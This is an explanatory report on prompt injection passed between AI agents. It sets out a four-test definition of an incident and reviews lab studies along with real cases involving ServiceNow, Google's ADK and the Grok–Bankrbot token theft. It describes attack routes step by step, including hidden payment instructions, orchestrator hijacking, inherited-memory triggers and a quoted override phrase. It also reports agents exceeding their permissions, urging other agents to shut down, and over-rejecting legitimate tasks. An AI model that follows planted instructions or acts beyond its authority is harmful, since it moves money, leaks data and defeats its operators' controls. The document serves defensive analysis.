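# Prompt injection passed between AI agents: whether incidents occur and how they are tracked

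## What counts as an incident of this kind

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. An attacker writes text that the model should only read, and the model follows it as an instruction. The attack matters more when the software is an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions, carries them out through tools such as an email account or a bank connection, and acts on the results. Some developers now link agents so that one hands work to another. Text planted for one agent can then lead another, with different powers, to move money or delete files. Researchers have demonstrated this many times, but it is much less clear how often it harms anyone, partly because people use "incident" to mean a theft, a laboratory demonstration or a suspicious email.

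Suppose a furniture wholesaler runs a mail agent, which reads the inbox, and a payments agent, which can send money from the firm's bank account. Each morning the owner asks the mail agent for a summary of new messages. The mail agent passes the summary to the payments agent, which matches invoices against orders. One day a stranger's email includes a line, in white type on a white background, telling any assistant that handles the message to arrange a payment of £4,000 to a given account before noon. The mail agent's summary lists an urgent payment of £4,000, with the account number, and the payments agent pays it. The stranger reached the payments agent only through the mail agent, which could not make payments itself.

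### Agents and planted text

An agent differs from other software that uses a model because it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes three steps that repeat: plan how to make progress on the task, act with the available tools, and observe the outcome. The study does not count a program as an agent if it only sends one prompt to a model and files the answer. The wholesaler's mail agent runs in a loop. It opens a message, looks up the sender in the supplier list, perhaps opens an attachment because of what it found there, and then writes. The result of each step goes back to the model as more text.

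A language model has no reliable way to keep its instructions apart from the other text it processes. David C's 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This is indirect prompt injection, because the attacker has no access to the system and only writes something that the system will later process. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types to the model. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, but programmers can close it by sending data in a form that the database engine never interprets as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict each token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far.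 David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of that sort.

Developers try to train their models to rank sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, reports that such training lowers the rate at which models propose unauthorised actions but makes compliance likely rather than certain. A ranking also works only if each piece of text arrives with its true source attached, and a second agent in the chain can separate the text from its source.

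### Delegation and the confused deputy

Delegation means one agent gives another a task, or a message that triggers action. Often an orchestrator divides a job and hands the parts to sub-agents. OpenAI's developer documentation describes a root agent that can spawn a tree of subagents, which share its model and tools and exchange messages. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, a subagent works in its own context (the text its model can draw on) and returns only a summary. Two or more agents form an agent chain when the output of one is the input of the next, and each transfer of content from one agent to the next is a hop. The wholesaler's chain has one hop, the minimum.

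Summarizing a message removes evidence that it may be an attack. The stranger's email came from an unknown sender and contained white text, but the payments agent sees neither clue. It receives only a line written and sent by the mail agent.

Security engineers call what happens next a confused deputy problem. A confused deputy is a component that somebody induces to use its authority for a person who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by Hardy, describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at the timesharing company Tymshare. The compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the operating system gave it permission to write files there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because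 the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy explained that the compiler ran on "authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and the user's request, and had no way to state which one it was using for a given file.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user passes this reference to the compiler, which gets no access from a file name alone.

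The payments agent is in the same position as the compiler. In the version of the problem that Reid and colleagues describe, an agent that lacks a permission asks an agent that has it to act, and the second agent accepts the request as legitimate. They consider language-model agents especially prone to this because developers do not generally train models to question the authority of the user prompting them. For a sub-agent, another agent takes the user's place. "Trust" between agents means only that the receiving agent acts on a message without checking where its content came from.

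Surapani and colleagues describe a case very similar to the wholesaler's. A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent but drops the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and executes the order. Every identity check along the way succeeds. They argue that to see the fault, one has to track who gave authority to whom separately from where content came from. At the wholesaler, authority runs from the owner to the mail agent to the payments agent. Content runs from the stranger to the inbox to the mail agent, and reaches the payments agent in the same message as the authority.

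Surapani and colleagues list three limits to the parallel with Hardy's compiler. A language model's decisions are probabilistic, so the same email might work once and fail the next time. Authority is spread over people, operators, agents and services rather than held by one program. The hostile request also arrives inside an email or a document, whereas Hardy's user made an explicit request to the compiler. David C goes further and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that designers can limit its confusion but not remove it.

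This kind of misuse is also easy to overlook afterwards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six security agencies in five countries, describes a scenario in which other agents rely on a procurement agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool in that agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action. The firm could easily record the loss as ordinary payment fraud.

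### Four tests

A case counts as an incident of prompt injection passed between agents when all four of these statements are true.

1. **Planting.** An outsider put the text where an agent would read it.
2. **Following.** An agent followed the text, or passed it on, as an instruction.
3. **Second action.** A second agent acted on what it received.
4. **Harm.** A real party suffered a consequence.

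Small changes to the wholesaler's morning make the case fail, and each failure has its own name.

| What happens at the wholesaler | Planting | Following | Second action | Harm | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mail agent relays the stranger's instruction and the payments agent pays | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Incident |
| The mail agent mistakes an old quotation for an invoice and the payments agent pays it | No | No | Yes | Yes | Accident without an attacker |
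| The mail agent leaves the hidden line out, or flags it as suspicious | Yes | No | No | No | Attempt |
| The mail agent has its own access to the bank and pays the stranger itself | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Single-agent injection |
| The mail agent relays the instruction and the payments agent refuses it | Yes | Yes | No | No | Near miss |
| The payments agent orders the payment and the bank blocks it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Near miss |
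| Researchers play the stranger against a copy of the system, with test money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Demonstrated attack |

At least one publicly reported theft, which involved the chatbot Grok and the trading agent Bankrbot, appears to pass all four tests.

The planting test defines an "outsider" by authority, not employment, so a warehouse clerk who hides an instruction in a shared delivery note is an outsider to the firm's payments. In a case from the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, a user outside the privileged IT group asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agent is a confused deputy, but the case fails the planting test because the user typed the request directly to it. Real accidents also fail the test because they involve no attacker. In August 2026, for example, the Australian Signals Directorate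 (2026) drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe and had removed another customer from a waiting list.

Text counts as injection, rather than plain deceit, if it changes what the agent is trying to do and not only what the agent takes to be true. Many hostile emails will do some of both. If the stranger sends a convincing forgery of a supplier's invoice, and the payments agent pays it because paying invoices is its job, the agent has been deceived, but it has treated the invoice as data rather than as instructions. The same forgery might have fooled a human clerk. Stolen credentials are also excluded, because a thief who logs in with the payments agent's token doesn't need any agent to follow instructions. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of authorisation in multi-agent systems,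 lists the theft and reuse of an agent's access token as a separate threat from the confused deputy, which it describes as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

A case can count even if the mail agent makes no mistake. The mail agent might accurately quote the hidden line as part of the email, and the payments agent might then follow it. This would count because the payments agent has followed planted text that it received from another agent.

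Public discussion skips the test of harm most often. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agent incidents as events involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. It builds on definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, whose list of harms covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights or of the laws that protect them, and damage to property, communities or the environment. The stolen £4,000 is harm to property. The OECD classes an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident" as only a hazard. That distinction is sound but too coarse for this purpose, because it groups together attempts, near misses and demonstrated attacks, which are evidence of different things. An attempt shows that somebody is trying, a near miss shows in addition that an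 agent in real use gave way or almost did, and a demonstrated attack shows only that the attack is possible.

Realised harm means a consequence that a real party suffered, so an attack on a live product does not establish it. Ezell and colleagues cite an exploit in which a malicious email let security testers extract sensitive information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, a real product. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) codes realised harm separately because of this distinction, and marks it as true only when a real party experienced the consequence. A researcher whose test affects people who never agreed to it has also caused realised harm. The cost of investigating should not count as harm, since otherwise every near miss that somebody investigated would become an incident.

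An agent can be compromised without causing a harmful action, as one experiment shows. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test system with a reviewing component, the Validator, and an Executor that could change a database. For part of the experiment, the researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals. Every unsafe task went through when there were no further checks, but none did when the Executor also required a signed token and consulted an independent policy. The Validator was compromised by design in every trial of both setups, so a count of compromised agents would not show whether any unsafe task went through.

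The same study shows that a failed attempt can still do harm. When Safin and colleagues planted a false approval in a document instead, the Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but it also rejected between 49 and 59 per cent of the legitimate ones because it treated the false approval as suspicious. A payments agent that reacted this way would leave genuine suppliers unpaid. Under the four tests this is still only an attempt, since no agent followed the instruction, but records should note the legitimate tasks that were rejected.

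Public accounts often don't show whether a case meets every test. A victim may know that money was taken and that a strange email came in, but have no proof that the email led to the loss. Such a case belongs in a separate total of possible incidents until evidence shows whether it meets the remaining test.

### What counts as a second agent

Reid and colleagues treat each running instance with its own context as a distinct agent, even when several instances share one design. On that view, an orchestrator and ten copies of itself are eleven agents, and text sent from one to another counts as passing between agents.

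An injection that passes from an agent to ordinary software does not count. Suppose the wholesaler has no payments agent, only a script that runs each night and pays every line marked "approved" in a spreadsheet. The mail agent writes the stranger's line into the spreadsheet, and the script pays it. The loss is the same, but no second model interpreted the text, so the case is a single-agent injection. Without this boundary, the category would include nearly every injection, because almost any agent's output ends up in some program. A component's label is a poor guide to which side of the boundary it falls on. Safin and colleagues describe their system as a four-agent pipeline, but in its basic form only the Researcher and the Validator run on a language model. The final step, into the Executor, passes an agent's output to conventional code.

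A record should also state whether the sending agent was delegating a task or writing to a peer. In delegation, the receiving agent's role is to carry out what the sender assigns, and the task carries some authority that a message between peers lacks. For example, the wholesaler's mail agent might write to a supplier's agent, which has no duty to obey it, and the supplier's agent might ship goods because of the message. This passes the second-action test, since one agent acted on what another sent, but the weakness is different. The supplier's agent failed to verify an unfamiliar sender, whereas the payments agent failed to question an agent it worked with. Agents can also affect each other without messages, when one edits a document that another reads.

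Indirect links between agents may be more common than formal ones. In mid-2026 Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of industry representatives and found that organisations rarely connect agents by design. Coding tools were an exception, with orchestrators that start worker agents for sub-tasks. Elsewhere, agents working for different people in the same organisation could interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. Reid and colleagues call the consultation a snapshot, and it was not a survey. Even so, an investigator who looks only for formal task assignments is likely to miss cases.

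### One case or many

The four tests determine whether something counts as an incident, but not how many incidents to count. Suppose the stranger sends the same email to 200 firms that all use the same mail agent. The payments agent pays at 30 of them, and at four of those it pays again after a follow-up email. Some months later, another attacker copies the trick against 50 firms. Five pay once each, including two that had already paid the first attacker.

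The correct total depends on what an analyst counts. There were 39 events, meaning separate runs of a chain from planted text to harm, and 33 victims. There were two campaigns, which both exploited the same vulnerability.

Counting vulnerabilities suits a vendor that has to fix them, but the total includes flaws that nobody has exploited, and it rises when researchers look harder. Counting campaigns stops one busy attacker from dominating the figures, but it gives a single £4,000 theft the same weight as a wave that hits a thousand firms, and someone has to establish that scattered cases come from the same attacker. Insurers and courts care about victims, though the victim can change. If the bank refunds the wholesaler, the loss becomes the bank's. Events are the best suited of the four to calculating a rate. A rate divides a count by the number of agents, tasks or hops exposed to the attack,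 and one run of a chain is comparable to one task. But an automated attack can produce thousands of events in an hour.

The best base unit is the event, provided each one is labelled with its campaign, its victim and the vulnerability behind it. Labelled events can be grouped to give any of the other totals, but a bare count of two campaigns can't be split back into 39 payments. Public reports seldom give enough detail to do this, and then it is more honest to count campaigns and say so. An incident catalogue, a maintained collection of reported events with labels and sources, may already be organised by campaign. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, give each campaign one record however many victims it had, so their total and an insurer's count of claims for the same month could differ by a large factor.

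An event counts once, however many hops it involves. If a stranger's instruction passes through five agents before the last one transfers money, that is one event with four hops. If the same run also empties the inbox, it is still one event, with two consequences.

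## How planted instructions move between agents, and how often they do in tests

Planted instructions can move between agents through several channels, including summaries like the one that carried the stranger's line to the wholesaler's payments agent. An orchestrator can send planted text to its sub-agents as part of a task, and a new sub-agent can receive it along with its parent's memory. A shared file or message board can hold the text until another agent reads it, and a weak agent can pass it to a stronger one when it asks for help. Researchers have tried each of these routes, in some cases on commercial platforms. The success rates they report range from zero to above 70 per cent, partly because they counted very different things as success.

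### Up through a summary

Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested the summary route on two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They filled a folder with records about invented people and events, added forged records that each contradicted a genuine one, and asked questions with two possible answers. A careful reader could spot two flaws in each forgery. It was older than the record it supposedly corrected, and it lacked the catalogue line that every genuine record carried.

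In some runs, a strong model searched the folder itself. In others, it had to delegate the search to either a cheaper model from the same company or a copy of itself. In Claude Code, the strong model was Opus 5 and the cheaper one was Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, respectively. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 180.

| Product and forgery | Strong model reads | Cheap model reads | Strong delegates to cheap | Strong delegates to its copy |
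|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, note signed by a "senior archivist" | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, note signed by a "senior archivist" | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegating to an equally strong model did almost no damage, which suggests that the main cause was using a weaker model as the reader. Even without a sub-agent, though, a plain notice of correction fooled Codex's strong model in 172 of 180 runs.

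Haiku's reports help explain the losses. When Opus 5 opened the five forged documents itself, it noted their missing provenance in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180. Opus 5 answered wrongly in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left out this warning, and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it. The signed note produced no such pattern, so missing warnings can't explain all the losses.

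Under the definition used here, these forgeries are deceit, not prompt injection. Wang and Mannby also planted explicit instructions addressed to automated readers, which is the textbook form of prompt injection. The agents, recent versions of two popular products, resisted these instructions everywhere but were deceived by false statements.

An error can also spread beyond the agent that was attacked. In a chain simulated by Wang and Mannby, an attacker persuaded a worker agent to give a wrong answer, which the worker reported to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' reports. Five aggregator models, including Opus 5, repeated the error in 751 of 757 cases. When the aggregators also received the source record, they made no errors in 780 trials.

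In *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tracked instructions hidden in retrieved content through a pipeline of ten agents, including a reviewer, a critic and a validator meant to catch mistakes. They ran it on GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5. In 61 to 72 per cent of runs, the instructions crossed at least two hops without any agent flagging them, and they typically crossed four to six. The pipeline recovered from fewer than one in ten. Crossing two hops unflagged is well short of causing a harmful action.

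Three other attacks in the same study scored higher, up to 86 per cent. They relied on forged plans, forged verdicts or impostor agents inside the pipeline, which an outsider who can only write a web page cannot introduce. The paper still ranks injection through retrieved content as the most effective attack, which contradicts its own figures.

### Down from an orchestrator

An instruction that alters an orchestrator's plan affects agents that never saw the planted text.

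Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured this in a six-agent system for analysing financial documents. They counted an attack as successful if the target agent did something outside its permitted scope. They report that cascading injection, their name for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination, succeeded 28 per cent of the time. This is the average of three attacks: steering a task to an unsuitable agent (32 per cent), corrupting the way the orchestrator combines results (28 per cent) and preventing it from ending a compromised job (24 per cent). For inter-agent injection, in which one agent's message manipulates the next, they report 31 per cent, the average of four attacks that range from 26 to 36 per cent.

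Both averages probably overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed against a current system. Paul and Nandy prepared 50 payloads for each attack and reworked the ones that failed in early rounds. They tried them on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024, and published only the highest of the three rates. The most successful inter-agent attack, at 36 per cent, also starts from an agent that is already compromised. An outsider would first need a planted document to work on the retrieval agent, which happened 48 per cent of the time. If the two steps were independent, a document would succeed at both about 17 per cent of the time (0.48 × 0.36).

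Paul and Nandy credit Lee and Tiwari with first showing, in 2024, that malicious prompts can copy themselves from agent to agent. Models have changed so much since then that this result is now mainly of historical interest. The same objection partly applies to tests run in 2026 on 2024 models.

Amazon's Bedrock Agents service offers a commercial example of the orchestrator route. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes an attack on a training app published by Amazon, in which a supervisor agent coordinates three agents that give energy advice. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, worked in four stages:

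1. Send a test message to find out whether a supervisor or a simpler router handles requests.
2. Get the supervisor to describe the agents under it.
3. Have it forward a message to one of them word for word.
4. Use that message to make the agent reveal its instructions or misuse a tool.

In the most serious example, the solar-panel agent opened a fraudulent ticket for a refund and account credits. But the attacker was a legitimate user typing into the chat window, so the attack does not count as a planted instruction. The researchers had also left Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks switched off. When they switched it on, it stopped all the attacks, and they found no flaw in Bedrock itself.

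Qiao, Cabilangan and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems*, also typed their instructions in directly, mostly to Llama 3 8B, a small and old model. They asked a root agent to make one of its sub-agents give up a secret. This failed in all five runs, but repeating the request up to 15 times worked in three of five. In a separate group chat, built with the AutoGen framework, one agent revealed a secret and the other two did not repeat it. With so few runs, these results are weak evidence either way. Zero successes in five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45 per cent.

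An attacker may be able to redirect an orchestrator without planting an instruction. Under A2A, a protocol that lets agents from different developers find and message each other, each agent publishes a card describing what it does. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini Pro choose between near-identical flight-booking agents, and the models picked the one with the more positive description about 98 per cent of the time. Someone who can list their own agent could attract tasks by describing it positively.

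### Inherited memory and tools

Some frameworks start a sub-agent with a copy of its parent's memory. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, studied the consequences in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people run on their own machines. If the framework copies everything, any text planted in the parent's memory is copied to the child. The same happens when the child starts its own sub-agents, so one injection at the root reaches every descendant.

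In the demonstration, the researchers told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever it saw the word "popcorn". They then had it spawn a sub-agent whose only job was to tell jokes about history. Nobody told the sub-agent about the file, but when a message contained "popcorn", the sub-agent read the file out, including text the researchers had added after it was spawned. OpenClaw also gives sub-agents nearly all of the available tools by default, so even one created only to tell jokes can run shell commands.

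Copying also makes cleanup harder. If someone finds the planted text and deletes it from the parent agent's memory, sub-agents that are already running still have their copies and can keep acting on them.

Cai and colleagues reproduced the weaknesses on models from five other vendors, which supports their view that the fault lies in the framework. But they give no success rates, and they put the popcorn rule into the main agent themselves, skipping the step that an outsider would find difficult. Two other open-source frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, pass less on to their sub-agents. They start each sub-agent from a prompt written for its role, so planted text spreads only if the parent happens to include it.

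### Shared files and message boards

An outsider can also leave text in a file or a forum, where an agent reads it hours or weeks later. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes automated attacks on OpenClaw-style assistants, divides such an attack into two phases. In the inject phase, content from an email or web page leads the agent to save a malicious instruction in its memory or configuration files, or to install a malicious skill. In the trigger phase, the agent acts on what it saved. *AutoRedClaw* covers single agents, but the same division applies when one agent saves the text and another reads it. A success rate for the trigger phase alone applies only to cases where the injection has already worked.

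The most detailed observations come from *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026). Twenty researchers interacted for two weeks with OpenClaw agents that had email, persistent memory and accounts on the chat service Discord. An agent named Ash followed a "constitution", a document that an outsider could edit. The outsider added invented holidays, one of which told Ash to get other agents to shut down. After a reminder to check the document, Ash emailed an agent named Flux to try to get it to shut down. Ash also sent the link to the document to a third agent, Jarvis, unprompted. The paper describes the email to Flux only as an attempt, so this is evidence that planted text left one agent, but not that a second agent acted on it.

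In the same project's twelfth case, an agent refused to pass on planted instructions. A researcher tried to get it to post a fake system notice on Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents. The notice contained encoded instructions for any agent that read it to email its identifier to an outside address and spread false news of a data wipe. The agent decoded the text, identified it as an attempt to extract data, and declined to post it. It also declined when the instructions came in an image, and it rejected more than 14 variations on fake override tags. Because the agent never posted the notice, the test didn't show whether agents reading Moltbook would have complied.

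Framing seems to matter a good deal. In another case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, and Ash sent a defamatory "emergency" warning to its entire mailing list. Agents also passed on useful warnings. An agent called Doug refused a suspicious request that another agent, Mira, had carried out. Doug then told Mira that the request looked like social engineering, and the two agreed on a more cautious policy. Shapira and colleagues did not document every failed attempt, so their cases can't be used to calculate a success rate.

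Planted instructions may work especially well in group chats. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark for injection attacks on single agents, reports that text planted in a group chat worked on all five models tested. Text planted in local documents worked between 0 per cent of the time (on Claude Opus 4.6) and 50 per cent (on GLM-5). The chat result was the same across models, which suggests that the agent software itself handles chat messages badly.

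### Recruiting a more powerful agent

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to manage internal requests, and the agents in its Now Assist product can find one another and share work. The security company AppOmni showed how an ordinary support ticket could exploit this, a finding that The Hacker News (2025) reported that November. The attack went as follows:

1. A user with few rights files a ticket and puts instructions in its description.
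2. An administrator asks an agent that categorises tickets to deal with it.
3. That agent can't carry out the instructions, so the platform finds a record-management agent that can.
4. The record-management agent copies text from a ticket that the attacker cannot open into one that the attacker can.

Both agents ran with the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the task. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other trials, AppOmni got agents to give a user the administrator role and to send data out by email.

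ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and it updated its documentation. By default, the platform puts agents that share a channel on the same team and lets them discover each other. The attack depends on letting tools run without supervision. If a person has to approve each change, that person can see the last step before it happens. AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring these agents, reports no success rate.

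*I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026), published by the company Pillar Security, is the original account of a comparable finding about the public code repository for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK), a toolkit for building agents. The OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026) is a short AI-generated summary of the finding.

Anyone could submit a proposed code change to the repository, and a triage agent would read it, label it and comment. A second, more powerful agent ran only when a trusted contributor posted a comment beginning with a particular mention. The triage agent's account was also trusted, so if planted text got it to begin a comment with that mention, the second agent would run and take the rest of the comment as its prompt.

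In the test, the triage agent ignored the planted text at first but complied once the text described the hand-off as a routine step under the project's contribution rules. The powerful agent could run any shell command, which exposed an access token. An attacker could use that token to edit other people's comments and fake an approving review, though a human maintainer would still have had to merge the code. Three days after reporting this to Google, Lisichkin reported a similar path through newly added workflows, in which text in a bug report could start a code-writing agent and expose longer-lived credentials.

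Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of agent-to-agent exploitation in a real production environment. The weakness was in a real environment, but Pillar demonstrated one agent triggering another in a replica it had built. On the live repository, a different researcher had already made the triage agent print a marker phrase, and Pillar gave Google a log of injection attempts by other people. There is no sign that the second agent on the live repository ever acted for an attacker. Google declined to pay a reward for the first report because the attack still required deceiving a maintainer. It hardened the repository anyway, and by early July 2026 it had removed the workflows named in the second report.

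### What the percentages count

The main results from tests with more than one agent are hard to compare, and averaging them would be meaningless.

| Test | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Mannby, Claude Code with a cheap sub-agent | Wrong answer taken from a forged record | 11 and 42 per cent |
| Wang and Mannby, Codex with a cheap sub-agent | Wrong answer taken from a forged record | 24 per cent |
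| Bappy and colleagues, injection through retrieved content | Text crosses two or more hops unflagged | 61 to 72 per cent |
| Paul and Nandy, inter-agent | An agent acts outside its scope | 31 per cent |
| Paul and Nandy, cascading | An agent acts outside its scope | 28 per cent |
| Safin and colleagues, forged approval in a document | An unsafe action goes through | 0 per cent |
| Qiao and colleagues, request to reveal a secret | The secret comes out | 0 of 5; 3 of 5 with repetition |

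The table leaves out the 100 per cent figure that Safin and colleagues report for memory poisoning, because it comes from trials in which a forging routine replaced the Validator, which guaranteed the result.

### Why a test rate is not an incident rate

Tests can overstate or understate how often real attacks succeed. Researchers choose attacks that have a good chance of working. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which attackers could read the whole conversation leading up to the injection point and knew the exact action they had to cause. The stranger who emails the wholesaler knows neither. But competitors had only a single turn, while a real attacker can send another email, and the trials on Llama 3 8B suggest that repeated attempts help.

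The choice of model matters just as much. On *LivePI*, the overall attack success rate ranged from 10.7 per cent against Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6 per cent against Gemini 3.1 Pro. In Claude Code, replacing the cheap sub-agent with a copy of the strong model reduced the number of wrong answers from 75 to zero. An incident rate would have to reflect the mix of models firms use, including the cheap ones they choose for routine reading.

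Many tests also leave out defences that a firm might have, such as Bedrock's guardrail. In a smaller trial by Wang and Mannby, telling the system that the records might be unreliable cut wrong answers from 15 in 40 to 1 in 40. Paul and Nandy report that four defences together reduced the overall success rate of their attacks from 31.2 to 4.2 per cent.

Some of those gains may not carry over to real systems. Paul and Nandy report that inter-agent injection fell from 31 to 2.8 per cent, which they attribute to signed messages with a record of their origin. But a signature proves only who sent a message. If the wholesaler's mail agent has followed the stranger's instruction, it will sign the resulting payment request like any other. Safin and colleagues tested a version of this problem by giving the attacker the signing key. Signed tokens then made no difference, but independently checking whether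 the policy allowed the action gave full protection. That comparison used one random seed and 60 tasks for each condition.

The same team reduced the Validator's wrongful rejections of legitimate tasks from 49 to 7 per cent by adding an agent that removed suspicious claims of prior approval from the Validator's input. The Validator also began to approve a few unsafe tasks, about 4 per cent, but the later checks blocked them.

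None of these tests measures exposure, meaning how often agents at work meet planted text in the first place. The expected number of incidents is roughly

N × a × s × h,

where N is the number of times a chain runs, a is the share of runs that meet planted text, s is the share of those in which the text works across every hop, and h is the share of successes that harm someone. A laboratory estimates s. It sets a to 1, because every trial contains an attack, and it usually has no victim from which to estimate h.

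Suppose that s is 31 per cent and that every success does harm. If one run in 10,000 is exposed to planted text, a million runs will produce about 31 incidents. If one run in 10 million is exposed, the same million runs will produce about 0.03. A better laboratory test would make s more precise but would not narrow that thousandfold gap.

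## Reported cases, judged one by one

Laboratory experiments show that planted instructions can pass from one agent to another, but only real incidents can show whether anyone has lost something as a result. Four cases from 2026 are the obvious candidates: a theft of tokens through the chatbot Grok, an unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline, the $6.3 billion theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and an attack on the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Each involved AI tools and a real victim. Only the Grok theft appears to pass all four tests, and the post that started it is no longer public.

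### Grok and Bankrbot

Grok, xAI's chatbot, replies in public when someone tags it on the social network X. Bankrbot, which belongs to the cryptocurrency service Bankr, also reads posts on X and can send tokens when an account asks it to. On 4 May 2026, Bankrbot announced that it had moved 3 billion DRB (DebtReliefBot, a cryptocurrency token) from a wallet assigned to Grok to a stranger's wallet.

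The fullest account is CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026), which draws on posts on X and the public record of the transfer. Grok had a wallet because Bankr creates one for every X account that interacts with it. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. A public reply from Grok's account could therefore work as a payment order from the wallet's holder. The theft reportedly took four steps:

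1. Before the theft, the attacker found that the wallet held a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a digital membership card that expanded what the wallet could transfer.
2. The attacker tagged Grok in a post that contained a payment instruction in Morse code, with some odd formatting mixed in.
3. Grok translated the Morse code into plain English in a public reply, which included Bankrbot's tag.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command and sent the tokens.

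The attacker never needed the wallet's private keys.

Accounts of the first step differ. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026), the attacker reportedly sent the NFT to Grok's wallet. If so, a stranger could increase the wallet's powers without any injection, just by sending it an NFT, and the theft depended on a badly designed permission as well as on injection. If the NFT was already there, the attacker only had to notice it. The difference matters for fixing Bankr, but it doesn't affect any of the four tests.

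Estimates of the tokens' value range from $150,000 to $200,000. CryptoSlate put it at roughly $155,000 to $200,000, and the headlines of the two news reports attached to the database entry give $150,000 and $200,000. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, gives $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and $155,000 to $180,000 in the next. The number of tokens is a better figure to record because anyone can check it on the blockchain, whereas the dollar value depends on which price the analyst used.

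0xDeployer said that the attacker had returned 80 per cent and that the rest would be discussed with the DRB community. If the 80 per cent also applies to the dollar value, between $30,000 and $40,000 was still missing. Some reports called the missing part an informal bug bounty, but the attacker kept it without the owner having offered it. The case would pass the harm test even after a full refund, because the wallet's holder had lost control of the tokens. It is less clear who bore the remaining loss. 0xDeployer said that neither Bankr's staff nor xAI's controlled the wallet, and the database entry lists DRB token holders among those allegedly harmed.

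The largest gap in the evidence is the attacker's post, which has been deleted. CryptoSlate could not review it and relied on other people's descriptions, some of which suggest that the attacker also split the command into pieces for Grok to join. In the AI Incident Database's version, the attacker asked Grok to translate the message and relay it to Bankrbot, so Grok carried out a request to contact another agent. CryptoSlate describes only a translation that happened to include the tag. Both versions pass the following test, since an accurate relay is enough.

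The planting test is harder to apply because the attacker typed to Grok, and a request that a user types directly to an agent normally fails this test. Unit 42's attack on Amazon's energy-advice app failed it for that reason, even though a first agent also forwarded the attacker's words to a second. The two cases differ in whose authority the second agent used. In the Amazon app, the agents were working for the user in the chat window. Bankrbot was acting for the holder of Grok's wallet. The attacker had no authority over that wallet and could order a payment only by getting the words into a reply from Grok's account. The stranger who emailed the wholesaler was in the same position. Counting the theft as planted is a judgement, though, and an analyst who regards everyone on X as a legitimate user of Grok could reasonably call it a direct injection and leave it out.

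Another objection is that Bankrbot was only a command parser, ordinary software that finds and executes text in a set format. If so, only one agent was involved, and the theft was a single-agent injection. CryptoSlate's description of an interface that watched public output for formatted commands gives this objection some support. But Bankr also accepts natural-language requests to send tokens, which are hard to handle with a parser alone.

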